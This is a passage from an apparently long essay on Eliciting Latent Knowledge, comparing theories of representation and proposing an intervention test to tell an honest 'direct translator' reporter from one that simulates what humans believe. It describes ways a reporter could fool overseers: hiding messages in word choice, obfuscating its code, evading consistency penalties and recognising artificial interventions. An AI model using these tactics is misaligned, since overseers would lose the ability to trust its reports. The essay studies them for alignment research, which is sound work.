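| The answer matches the truth about the diamond | 100 | 80 |
| The answer matches the owner's label | 80 | 100 |

A single on-off state has too little structure for a structural correspondence, but Shea requires correlations, like structural correspondences, to play an unmediated role. Suppose success means matching the truth. The simulator's state matches the owner's belief in all 100 episodes, but this helps only in the 80 where her belief about the diamond is true. The belief contributes to success through its connection with the diamond, so its role is mediated and fails Shea's requirement. The simulator's state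 therefore represents the diamond, and misrepresents it in the other 20 episodes.

If success means matching the label, the diamond contributes to success only by affecting what the owner believes. The simulator's state then represents her belief and is always accurate. By the same reasoning, the direct translator's final state also represents her belief, and it is wrong in the 20 episodes where it matches the diamond but not her belief. A researcher using this standard would classify the direct translator, the reporter ARC wants, as a poor model of the owner.

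The choice of standard depends on what stabilised the reporter's behaviour. Training adjusts the reporter according to the labels, and the diamond affects the loss only by affecting the labels. This favours the label standard even when all the labels are true. But developers build a reporter to find out about diamonds, and Shea allows deliberate design to supply a task function. Rupert (2021), discussing Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that Shea mostly sets such cases aside, because a designer's intentions already have content and so can't explain how content first arises in nature. Developers don't need to explain that, so they can reasonably use their own purpose as the standard.

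But then inspecting the network is not enough to determine the content. Two teams could train reporters on the same 80 untampered episodes, one using the owner's labels and the other using readings from a scale under the pedestal. The training data would be identical, so the two networks could end up with the same weights. On Shea's theory, the networks may still have different contents if the source of the feedback determines the task function. On Cummins's theory, they have the same content because their vehicles have the same structure. His account of content is wholly internal, unlike Shea's, although he needs facts about function to determine the target.

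Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by applying Shea's condition to the predictor first. The predictor learns from recorded camera footage, so its success doesn't depend on the owner's labels. A predictor that tracked only the diamond would forecast the toy video correctly in 80 of the 100 episodes, while one that also tracked tampering would be right in all of them. The correspondence with both the diamond and the tampering explains the extra 20 successes, and it gives the predictor's variables content before anyone attaches a reporter. They can then ask which of these variables the reporter reads.

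The predictor could also represent the owner's beliefs about the vault. Suppose the owner calls the guards whenever she thinks the diamond is missing, and the guards then appear on camera. Her belief is one of the causes of the footage, so tracking it with a human-belief variable would also help the predictor succeed. The predictor could have both a vault variable and a human-belief variable, each with the content its label suggests.

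Rupert objects to basing content on success at all, because he thinks cognitive science explains patterns of behaviour whether or not the behaviour is successful. Explanations of delusions are likely to appeal to representations, but it makes little sense to call a delusion of grandeur a success or a failure. Nor is it a success or a failure to say "lamp" after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it. Shea could answer that a state acquires its content in successful cases and keeps it in other cases. Rupert doubts this, because on Shea's theory a state counts as the same type only if the system processes it in the same way, and disordered thinking may process it differently.

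The objection has some force for reporters, because developers care most about situations unlike those in training, where a stronger AI runs the vault and the network may process its states in new ways. A variable that represented the diamond throughout training might have a different role in those situations, and its past success would then be weak evidence of what it represents now.

### The 2021 report's criteria for knowledge

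Christiano, Cotra and Xu faced a similar question when they said that a predictor "knows" something, and they offered informal criteria for it. Some feature of the model's computation must correlate with the fact, and that correlation must cause the model to achieve a lower loss, so a feature that matches the fact without helping the model doesn't count as knowledge.

These criteria are close to Shea's account of content. Both require that a match with the world explain success, and neither can be checked from the activations alone, because the loss compares the model's output with something outside the model. The check also has to use the right loss, since the predictor's loss depends on camera footage and the reporter's on human labels. The same feature could count as knowledge of the diamond under the predictor's loss and as a source of error under the reporter's.

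Shea's "unmediated" clause makes us ask whether a unit helps because of the diamond or because of the owner's belief, which the informal criteria leave open. Her belief has a correlation of about 0.65 with the presence of the diamond over the 100 episodes and a perfect correlation over the 80 untampered ones, so a unit that tracks her belief will also correlate with the diamond. If the unit lowers the loss, someone might credit the model with knowledge of the diamond because of that correlation.

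His structural condition is also stricter. The informal criteria for knowledge can apply to a single feature, so a model could satisfy them with a simple diamond detector. An exploited structural correspondence involves several vehicles and a relation to which the system is sensitive. A model can know where the diamond is without meeting this condition, but the condition gives the researcher more relations to check when she is unsure which fact a feature stands for.

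### Whether structural representations are representations

Some philosophers doubt that an exploited resemblance is enough to make a state a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asked what job a state must do to count as one. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) illustrates this question with a physiologist who tells us that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then describes the hormones and the filtering units. We would have a good explanation of filtering but no reason to call any part of the process a representation.

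Ramsey thinks the same applies to *receptors*, states that respond reliably to some condition and trigger a reaction. He accepts structural representations because they function as internal models that stand in for something outside the system. He also thinks theories based on neural networks usually describe receptors. If he is right on both points, a search for representations inside a network may find only receptors. Morgan disagrees with him about networks, pointing out that much research treats a trained network as embodying the structure of its task.

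Morgan's main argument is that structural representations and receptors are the same kind of state, because anything that meets the conditions for one also meets the conditions for the other. He thinks the two seem different because people confuse structural representations with the mental models they use in memory and imagination, when the thing represented is absent. Structural representations in Ramsey's sense occur even in plants, so they can't be what distinguishes minds.

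Facchin observes that philosophers of cognitive science have become increasingly attracted to structural representations. Artiga lists him, Morgan, and Nirshberg and Shapiro as critics who argue that ordinary detectors also count as structural representations. For instance, a thermostat's bimetallic strip is a standard example of both structural resemblance and a detector.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend a difference by considering what explains success. If we hold the strip's curvature constant and change the room's temperature, the furnace behaves as before but no longer keeps the room at the right temperature. The match between curvature and temperature therefore explains the thermostat's success, even though the curvature alone explains its behaviour. Critics answer that the same is true of a cell in a frog's eye that makes the frog snap at flies. If we make the cell fire when there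 is no fly, the frog still snaps but catches nothing.

The critics' reply seems correct, and it also applies to the reporters. Suppose we hold the simulator's final state constant. If we remove the diamond, the simulator's answer becomes false, and if we change the owner's belief, its answer no longer matches her label. Both results show that some match contributes to success by some standard, but they don't show which standard to use or that the state is part of a structure.

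Artiga thinks that many critics and defenders are using different definitions. Under a weak definition, the system uses each vehicle successfully, and a structural correspondence explains how. Under a stronger definition, the system must also use the relations between vehicles. For example, someone planning a trip from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe relies on the connections and distances between the dots as well as on which dot is which city. The cricket's ultrasound cell, which is a detector, meets only the weak definition.

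He doesn't think this rescues the view. A broad definition includes too much. If the view's defenders add conditions, such as a rich structure or use when the represented thing is absent, those conditions may explain what the defenders say resemblance explains. *Explaining cognitive phenomena with internal representations* tries to meet Ramsey's challenge by drawing on mechanistic explanation, which explains an ability by describing the parts of a mechanism and what each part does. On such accounts, a component is a representation if it serves as a map or model for the rest of the system. They need not claim that every representation works this way, and a version without that claim seems the most defensible for ELK, because it allows a translator to represent the diamond through a simple correlation.

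A more serious objection is that resemblance contributes nothing of its own. Shea argued earlier that biological function alone determines content in Millikan's theory, and that her requirement of an isomorphism adds nothing. Critics make a similar objection to O'Brien and Opie's theory. A rough map of one town may also fit another town, an amusement park or an office floor, and only its use makes it a map of the first town. If use always determines what a vehicle represents, a researcher could study use and ignore structure.

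Shea gives a good reply in his later book, where he imagines adding a place cell to the rat's network that never responds directly to any location. The new cell would still represent a place because of its connections with the other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a place because of its distance from the labelled ones. The cell therefore gets its content from the network's structure, even though the rat's use of the network ties the whole network to the maze.

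The predictor's variable for undetected tampering is in a similar position. No label in the 80 training episodes refers to it, because T is off in all of them. The researcher can still tell from its place among the other variables that it represents something, besides the diamond itself, that makes the video show a diamond. In the toy vault, its place doesn't fully identify it, since a fake diamond on the pedestal would have the same effect on the video. To distinguish a fake from a compromised camera, she would need a predictor with more variables, such as one for the weight on the pedestal.

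## Stating the test so that it separates the two reporters

Suppose the researcher has worked out what each of the predictor's variables represents, partly from its place among the others. The simple rule, which sorts reporters by whether they read world variables or rely on a model of a human, then classifies both reporters in the toy vault correctly. But it fails on reporters that differ only slightly from these two, and on some questions a good reporter should be able to answer.

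### A model of someone who models the vault

The owner's picture of the vault matches the vault if she understands it, and a simulator that models her matches her picture. Let f map the simulator's variables to the owner's, and let g map the owner's variables to the things in the vault. When two of the simulator's variables are related, the owner's variables that f maps them to have a matching relation, and so do the things in the vault that g maps those variables to. Applying f and then g therefore gives a structural correspondence between the simulator and the vault.

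So a human simulator would pass a test that looked only for resemblance to the vault, and the better the owner understood the vault, the closer the resemblance would be. The direct translator also joins two correspondences. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe it as translating first from the predictor's variables to reality and then from reality to the human's variables, though they have no precise way to specify these functions. The translator depends only on the human's concepts, whereas the simulator matches the vault only if her beliefs are true. Shea's "unmediated" condition excludes a match that depends on her beliefs, but the researcher still needs a way to detect such a match in a network.

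### Computing a human's belief without modelling a human

A reporter could read the variables for D and T and answer "present" if either holds. It contains no model of the owner and does not use the predicted video, so it counts as direct under the simple rule. But D or T holds exactly when the video shows a diamond, so the reporter's answer always matches what the owner would believe. It is therefore wrong in all 20 tampered episodes.

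Training could produce a reporter like this. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator needs the end of the predicted video to determine whether a person would notice anything.

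In their counterexample, a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has computed that the tampering succeeds, it has not yet computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already determine that no human will think he did. A reporter that has to answer early can save time by stopping when it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or a human will believe it is. Training may select this shortcut if it ever helps. The "D or T" reporter is a small version of this reporter.

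### A story picked at random

A human simulator's answer depends only on the observations, so some contestants for the Alignment Research Center's prizes suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Center replied that a reporter could use this state as a *random seed*, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices, to pick one of the stories that a human would consider consistent with the video.

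In the toy vault, suppose the owner thinks that when the video shows a diamond, there is a 90% chance it is there and a 10% chance of a trick. The reporter uses an arbitrary formula to turn the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "absent" if the number is below 0.1. The researcher then removes the diamond from the predictor's state and leaves the video unchanged. The number changes, and if the old and new numbers are independent, the answer goes from "present" to "absent" 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and from "absent" to "present" another 9%. The answer depends on the variable for the diamond, but it is as likely to change the wrong way as the right way.

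Other contestants wanted to reward answers that are *useful* to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions humans have no evidence about, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Stricter versions of the proposal make hiding messages harder, but the Center could still describe situations where it works. A reporter can therefore convey a lot of information about the predictor's state while giving false answers about the vault.

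### Questions about beliefs, and questions that use human concepts

Sometimes a direct reporter has to read a human-belief variable. Suppose a guard walks behind the fake screen, sees the empty pedestal and keeps quiet. Someone asks the reporter whether the guard thinks the diamond is there. The correct answer is "no", and the direct way to get it is to read the predictor's variable for the guard's belief. A human simulator would answer "yes" if the owner, watching the screen, would assume that the guard was fooled too. A rule against reading human-belief variables would therefore reject the direct reporter, even though its answer is correct.

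A direct translator also needs definitions of human concepts, but not human inference. A definition takes the state of the world and gives the value of a concept, while human inference takes observations and gives a conclusion about the world. In Christiano and colleagues' Game of Life example, the translator needs only a list of the cell patterns that correspond to each object, while the simulator needs the human's expectations about how objects behave.

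Christiano and colleagues also discuss a case where the line between the two reporters is hard to draw. Humans think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the AI should not say that miasma was present, even though the humans might. The meaning of "miasma" depends partly on a mistaken theory, so a reporter can hardly use the concept without some of the humans' reasoning. They set such cases aside and focus on "narrow" questions, such as the one about the diamond, whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened.

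### A simulated human who reasons better

A reporter can simulate someone other than the actual owner. If it simulates the diligent observer, who checks all hundred software flaws, it can match even the labels of a trusted person who runs the vault. Christiano and colleagues add that such a reporter would make a mistake in training only when the predictor had missed the tampering. The direct translator would also be wrong in that case, so no training episode favours it.

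Suppose 15 of the 20 tampered episodes in the toy vault exploit a software flaw that a diligent person could find by studying the actions, and the other 5 rely on physics that no human understands. The ordinary simulator is right in 80 episodes, the simulator of the diligent person in 95, and the translator in all 100. The Alignment Research Center sees the same weakness in training on a series of better and better evaluators, because that training might produce a simulator of a later evaluator who still misses some kinds of tampering.

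### The two-part test

These cases suggest that the researcher should look at how a reporter's answer *depends* on the truth and on human opinion, rather than at which variables it contains. For a question about some state of affairs Z, let B be what a human would conclude about Z from everything she can observe. A reporter answers the question directly if it meets two conditions:

- When Z changes and B stays fixed, the answer changes to match Z.
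- When B changes and Z stays fixed, the answer stays the same.

The test must hold B fixed. In an untampered episode, if we take away the diamond, the video shows an empty pedestal and the human simulator answers "absent". Its answer changes with the truth only because the owner's belief changes too.

Philosophers have used a similar idea to define knowledge. Robert Nozick held, roughly, that a belief *tracks the truth* if the person would hold it were it true and would not hold it were it false. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post that relates ELK to philosophy, treats the ascription of meaning as the central problem and includes a proposal under the heading of truth-tracking. The human simulator tracks the truth in Nozick's sense in the untampered vault. The two-part test is stricter because it separates the truth from the human's evidence for it.

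Three settings of the toy vault are enough to apply both conditions:

| Diamond (D) | Tampering (T) | Human's conclusion (B) | Direct translator | Human simulator | "D or T" reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | present | present | present | present |
| no | yes | present | absent | present | present |
| no | no | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Going from the top row to the middle row removes the diamond but doesn't change the human's conclusion, and only the translator's answer changes. Going from the middle row to the bottom row changes her conclusion but not the diamond, and the translator's answer stays the same while the other two change. None of the 100 episodes has the combination in the top row, so the researcher would have to create it by changing the predictor's internal state.

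The Alignment Research Center illustrates the second condition with a series of thefts. In each one a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. A direct translator says every time that the diamond is gone, which is true, but a human simulator says so for the first nine attempts and then switches. The Center considered penalising such sudden switches when the predictor's state has barely changed, but rejected the idea because a small change in the state may stand for a large change in the world, as when a predictor stores facts as sentences and inserts the word "not". The two-part test avoids this problem by specifying which fact has to stay the same.

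The researcher should try both values of B. Four rules for combining D and B give the right answer on the 80 untampered episodes. A reporter could answer "present" when D holds, when the human believes it does, when either is true, or only when both are. The top two rows of the table rule out the second and third rules, but not the "both" rule, which differs from direct translation only when the diamond is present and the human thinks it is missing. The toy camera always shows the diamond when it is present, so the researcher would have to change the predictor's variable for the video to create this case. A reporter that follows the "both" rule never gives false reassurance, so some developers might accept it.

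### How the test handles the hard cases

The test rejects the simulator that resembles the vault only indirectly, as long as the researcher hasn't confused the vault's variables with the owner's picture of them. If she has, she changes the owner's picture when she means to change the diamond. The simulator's answer then follows the change and the translator's does not, so the test accepts the simulator and rejects the translator. The test therefore depends on identifying Z correctly.

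The reporter that uses a random seed also fails if the researcher repeats the test and checks the direction of each change. In 100 trials where she removes the diamond but keeps the video the same, about 9 of its answers would change from "present" to "absent", compared with all 100 of the translator's. If she counted any change as a success, this reporter would get about 18.

For the question about the guard, Z is the guard's belief and B is what the owner would conclude about it. A reporter passes if it reads the variable for the guard's belief. The test cannot separate the two reporters if the question is what the owner herself will conclude, since Z and B are then the same and cannot change separately. This matters little, because an accurate simulator of the owner answers that question correctly.

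Suppose the owner starts to count the vault's doorway as "inside". Her conclusion about a diamond in the doorway changes, and a direct translator's answer should change too. So when the researcher changes B, she has to change what the human infers without changing what the human's words mean. She can do this for "the diamond is in the room", but for "miasma" it is unclear whether inference and meaning can be separated.

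A simulated human who reasons better is the hardest case. If B is the ordinary owner's conclusion, a simulator of the diligent person may pass the second condition, because its answers don't follow the owner's mistakes. The researcher can fix this by holding *all the observations* constant instead of one person's conclusion. Any simulated human, however clever, must then keep the same conclusion, because she reasons from the same actions and the same video. If we put the diamond back in an episode with the software flaw without changing the observations, the simulator of the diligent person still answers "absent". It fails even on tampering that people can understand, so the researcher doesn't have to wait for an attack that defeats everyone.

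This remedy works only for reporters that reason from the observations. Another reporter could answer "present" if D *or* T₂ holds, where T₂ is the tampering that nobody understands. It gives the diligent person's answer in all 100 episodes, but it uses only world variables. Whenever T₂ is off, its answer matches D, so it passes both conditions. The researcher can expose it only by turning T₂ on, which means finding and changing a variable that corresponds to nothing in her understanding of the vault. If the predictor also has no separate variable for the diamond, because it uses different concepts, she can't even start the test. This seems the most serious gap in the test, since ELK is meant to reveal undetectable tampering.

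### Penalties on complexity, computation and inconsistency

Christiano and colleagues instead tried to separate the two reporters during training. They looked for a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the loss, that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the labels equally well.

A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small, but it favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, which has a fixed size, while the translator has to describe how the predictor represents each human concept, and that description grows with the predictor. In the Game of Life, the translator has to store every cell of each pattern, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules by which humans predict the objects' behaviour grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when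 the patterns are large enough.

Penalising computation time looks a little better. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to do the human's inference as well. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, just searching them could take longer than simulating a person. The penalty would favour the translator only if the training questions required hard enough human inference and translation made them easier. An encrypted message would be very hard for the simulator to decode, but it might be too hard for the translator as well. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that would work, and they thought this approach was more promising than the earlier ones.

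They also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which makes sense only in one predictor. The simulator needs only the variables for the video, so it would work with many. But a simulator could make a few spot checks on the predictor and give nonsensical answers if anything looked unfamiliar. It would then work with only one predictor, and the checks would be easy to add if that predictor was simple to describe, like a few laws of physics applied to a huge number of atoms.

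The most interesting penalty concerns patterns across many inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, helps corrupt the camera. Among episodes with this action, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human doesn't know what the action does, so when she sees a safe diamond, she thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25% of these episodes and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both, whereas independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, because the two events are independent in the predictor's model.

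The pattern appears because both of the simulator's answers depend on the same video. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers could penalise it, but they also describe how a reporter could evade the penalty by adjusting its answers until the suspicious correlation disappeared. The reporter would need information about where the human's expectations are wrong. It could get this from a model only twice the size of the human's, which would take trivial compute compared with running a predictor a trillion times larger.

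All of these penalties rely on something that usually accompanies simulation, such as a large human model or a long computation, and each counterexample simulates without it. The two-part test examines the dependence itself, so the simulator's size, speed and consistency don't matter. However, developers need to know where the predictor represents the diamond to apply the test, which the penalties don't require.

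One contest entry came closer to the two-part test by using the reporter to define interventions. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, a human proposes a different answer to a question. The training process finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer and then recomputes everything downstream. The human then judges whether the reporter's other answers are plausible.

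The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses one part of the computation as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the imagined situation and answers as a human thinking about that situation would. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that works, and the answers all look plausible.

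This trick depends on letting the reporter's own answers determine what to change. It is much harder to pull off if the researcher chooses the variable for Z from the predictor alone, before looking at the reporter. Training reporters to pass the test could still bring the trick back, because it might favour a reporter that recognises artificial changes and responds directly only to those. The test is therefore safer as a check on a finished reporter than as part of the loss.

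The Center also notes that a predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. If it keeps a list of claims in an internal language, the claim about the diamond might be third on the list in one episode and ninetieth in another, depending on which claims the predictor added first. The researcher would then have to find Z again in every episode.

### Keeping the reporter from modelling minds

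Another contest entry proposed a way to make the reporter "mind-blind". Developers would use a separate model to predict how humans would answer and explain their answers, and a detector to predict that model's activations from the reporter's. They would penalise the reporter whenever the detector succeeded. The idea was that a human simulator could easily stay hidden in the reporter's answers or weights, but would be harder to run on real inputs without leaving traces in the reporter's activations.

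The Alignment Research Center answered proposals of this kind, like the search for structural similarities, by pointing to simulators with scrambled code. Many researchers think *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting a program so that others can run it but learn almost nothing from its code, is possible. Much simpler scrambling would defeat the concrete proposals. But scrambling would not help a simulator pass the two-part test. Its answer depends only on the observations, so the answer can't change when the researcher changes the diamond and keeps the observations fixed.

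The hard cases show further problems with mind-blindness. The "D or T" reporter always gives the human's belief without modeling a mind, so the detector would find nothing. A reporter that correctly says what the guard believes would look suspicious, because it has to carry information about a human mind. Human concepts might also leave traces that help the detector, and then the penalty would fall on the direct translator too. If developers instead tried to stop the reporter from using the predictor's own model of humans, Christiano and colleagues expect that it could learn to simulate humans by itself.

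### Tracing the reasons for an answer

The approach that probably most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021 has more in common with structural resemblance. A person expects that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will usually still be there after 11, and both reporters' answers fit this expectation. The predictor might represent the two facts with two strongly connected neurons. The direct translator's answers would then be consistent because it exposes that connection. The human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent explanation of what the human sees. If researchers could trace why a reporter's answers are consistent, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart.

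Christiano and colleagues called the idea vague and had no good account of what a "reason" is. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses the same example. The Center does not expect anyone to *prove* that a complex predictor's weights make diamonds stay where they are, but it thinks researchers should be able to explain the pattern in some weaker sense. It had no adequate definition of such an explanation at the time, but it mentions causal scrubbing as one candidate. This method, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, checks an account of how a network works by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the account is right.

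The two-part test needs much less than a full explanation because it concerns only how one answer depends on one variable. The researcher also learns less from it. A reporter that passes the test when asked about the diamond may still simulate a human when asked about the guard, so she has to repeat the test for each kind of question she cares about.

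## Finding the model of the world and the model of the human inside a network

To run the two-part test, the researcher has to search thousands of unlabeled activations for the predictor's variable for the diamond and, if there is one, its variable for what the owner believes. Probes and representational similarity analysis are standard tools that can help, but both depend heavily on the examples and labels she supplies.

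### Reading a variable with a probe

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. To build one for the diamond, the researcher runs the predictor on many episodes and saves one layer's activations from each. She labels each episode "present" or "absent" and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the labels. Then she tests the formula on episodes she left out of the fitting.

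If the formula works on the new episodes, the layer contains information about the diamond in an easily extracted form. This doesn't show that the predictor uses the information. It also doesn't show that the predictor has a variable for the diamond, because the formula may build one by combining other variables.

A common precaution is to fit a second probe to shuffled labels. If the second probe does nearly as well on those, the first may have succeeded by memorising examples. Shuffling does not detect a probe that has found a different property that would give the same labels, such as what the video shows.

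### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between a system's responses instead of reading out one property. Neuroscientists use it to compare brains with computational models, whose parts don't correspond one to one with the brain's. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ and puts the results in a table of distances. A theory of what the system represents predicts another such table, and the researcher checks how well the two agree.

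This is a direct way to look for a structural correspondence, with distance between activation patterns as the relation R and some difference between situations as the relation S. The researcher fixes both relations and the pairing before looking, which avoids the most serious part of Newman's objection.

In the toy vault there are three kinds of episode and therefore three distances. Suppose the distance between two episodes is the number of variables on which they differ:

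| Episodes compared | Diamond and tampering | Owner's belief | All three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, no tampering / no diamond, no tampering | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Diamond, no tampering / no diamond, tampering | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No diamond, no tampering / no diamond, tampering | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The middle row distinguishes a layer that represents the vault from one that represents the owner's belief. Without tampered episodes, only the top row is left, and both layers give the same distance there. The last column shows a layer that carries the vault's state and the owner's belief with equal strength. It puts all three kinds of episode at the same distance from each other, so its table matches neither theory, even though a probe could still read out each variable separately.

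The choice of inputs can also mislead the researcher. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in a network's first few layers, so even random networks that behave quite differently can get a high similarity score. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes an experiment in which two networks looked alike on ordinary data, but their similarity dropped sharply on artificial data where features that usually occur together did not occur together. In the untampered vault, the diamond, its picture on the video and the owner's belief always occur together, so a high score there would be little evidence of which one a layer represents.

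A strong feature can also hide a weak one from a similarity score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports on small networks trained to output two features, one harder than the other. The similarity scores did not depend only on whether the networks had learned the same tasks. If most of a layer's activity in the predictor represents the video, an important variable for tampering that accounts for little of that activity could barely affect the score.

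### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have looked for world-like structure mainly in language models, which are trained to predict text and have no direct access to the things it describes. In an early study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and gave each sample coordinates in a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then put the colour words into simple sentences, such as ones saying that an object is red, and averaged the resulting activations in three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

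Abdou and colleagues used the 18 most common colour words, which form 153 pairs, for the similarity analysis. They compared the rankings of the pairs with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. BERT's best layer reached 0.24 with these controlled sentences, which means, ignoring ties, that the two rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons. When they shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained.

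Abdou and colleagues also fitted linear probes from the activations to the colour coordinates. After they subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled colours, BERT's best layer explained 76% of the variation. FastText explained 72%, and its τ was 0.23. FastText is a set of *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. The researchers concluded that large-scale training captures the structure of colour markedly better than simple word statistics, but BERT's lead over fastText is narrow on both scores.

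Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, saved the activations at the last word or word fragment of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and year of death. They scored the probes by *R²*, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

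Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has a separate on-off feature for each country. The probe can learn from its labels to add one latitude when the feature for France is on and another when the feature for Kenya is on. It then puts each place at the centre of its country, but only the probe contains the geography. The experiment would then follow Newman's recipe, because the labels would supply a relation that the network's own states may lack.

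To check, they held out one country at a time while training the probe. The error for a place was the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to the correct point than the place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. Holding out countries raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

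In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of this work with static word vectors in place of the model's activations. These vectors don't involve any processing of the name in context, so word associations alone can achieve at least their score. The table compares GloVe, one such set of vectors, with a small Llama-2 model and with an "oracle" that knows only which country a place is in or which century a person died in. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

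| What the prediction is based on | R² for places | Correlation within countries | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 |

The language model does much better than GloVe, but most of its lead comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Part of it also comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz removed that ambiguity by using vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, R² rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 and 0.82 on the same items.

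The Llama-2 activations contain more geographic information than the country alone, though. When Barenholtz removed everything in them that could be linearly predicted from the country, the overall R² fell almost to zero, but a new probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. In a harder test that held out one continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the continent's average position. Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

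Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such structure comes from. In language models, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. For words *i* and *j*, they assume

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) · P(*j*) · C(distance between *i* and *j*),

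where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the words occur together, P(*i*) and P(*j*) are their separate probabilities, and C is some function of the distance. Simple word-vector methods compress a table of these co-occurrences into a few numbers per word. When the table depends only on distance around a cycle, the best compression consists of sine and cosine waves. If *m* numbers the months, the two largest components of each month's vector are proportional to cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12), which are the coordinates of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

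The vectors for the months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted all the data on months occurring together. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" goes with December and "beach" with August), and a handful of them were enough to recover the order of the months. So the time of year shapes the statistics of many words, and the vectors reflect its structure.

These findings make it harder to call the match a coincidence, but they support one of the alternatives that Williams raised. The model's states may match the calendar because they match patterns in text, which in turn match the calendar. The match with text could be enough to explain the model's success at predicting text. On Shea's theory, to show that the model represents the seasons, a researcher would have to show that it exploits the relation between its states and the seasons themselves to perform some task.

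The same concern applies to a vault predictor, where a probe for the diamond might only be reading the predicted video. The natural control is a second probe fitted to that video alone. The second probe would find the diamond every time in the 80 untampered episodes, so a perfect score for the first probe on those episodes would not be evidence that the network has a separate variable for the diamond.

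Maps and calendars also differ from the vault because the facts they record are fixed. The position of Paris is the same in every text, but the diamond may be on its pedestal in one episode and gone in the next. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a closer precedent, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the current position of the pieces from the network's activations, although its input was only a list of moves.

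### Variables for what other people believe

Modeling beliefs helps a text predictor because people write what they believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare. Modeling the owner's beliefs would help a vault predictor in the same way if the owner's reactions appear in the footage.

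Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for separate representations of the truth and of a character's belief. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and gave it two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether Noor believes it. The labels differ only in the version where she doesn't see the swap.

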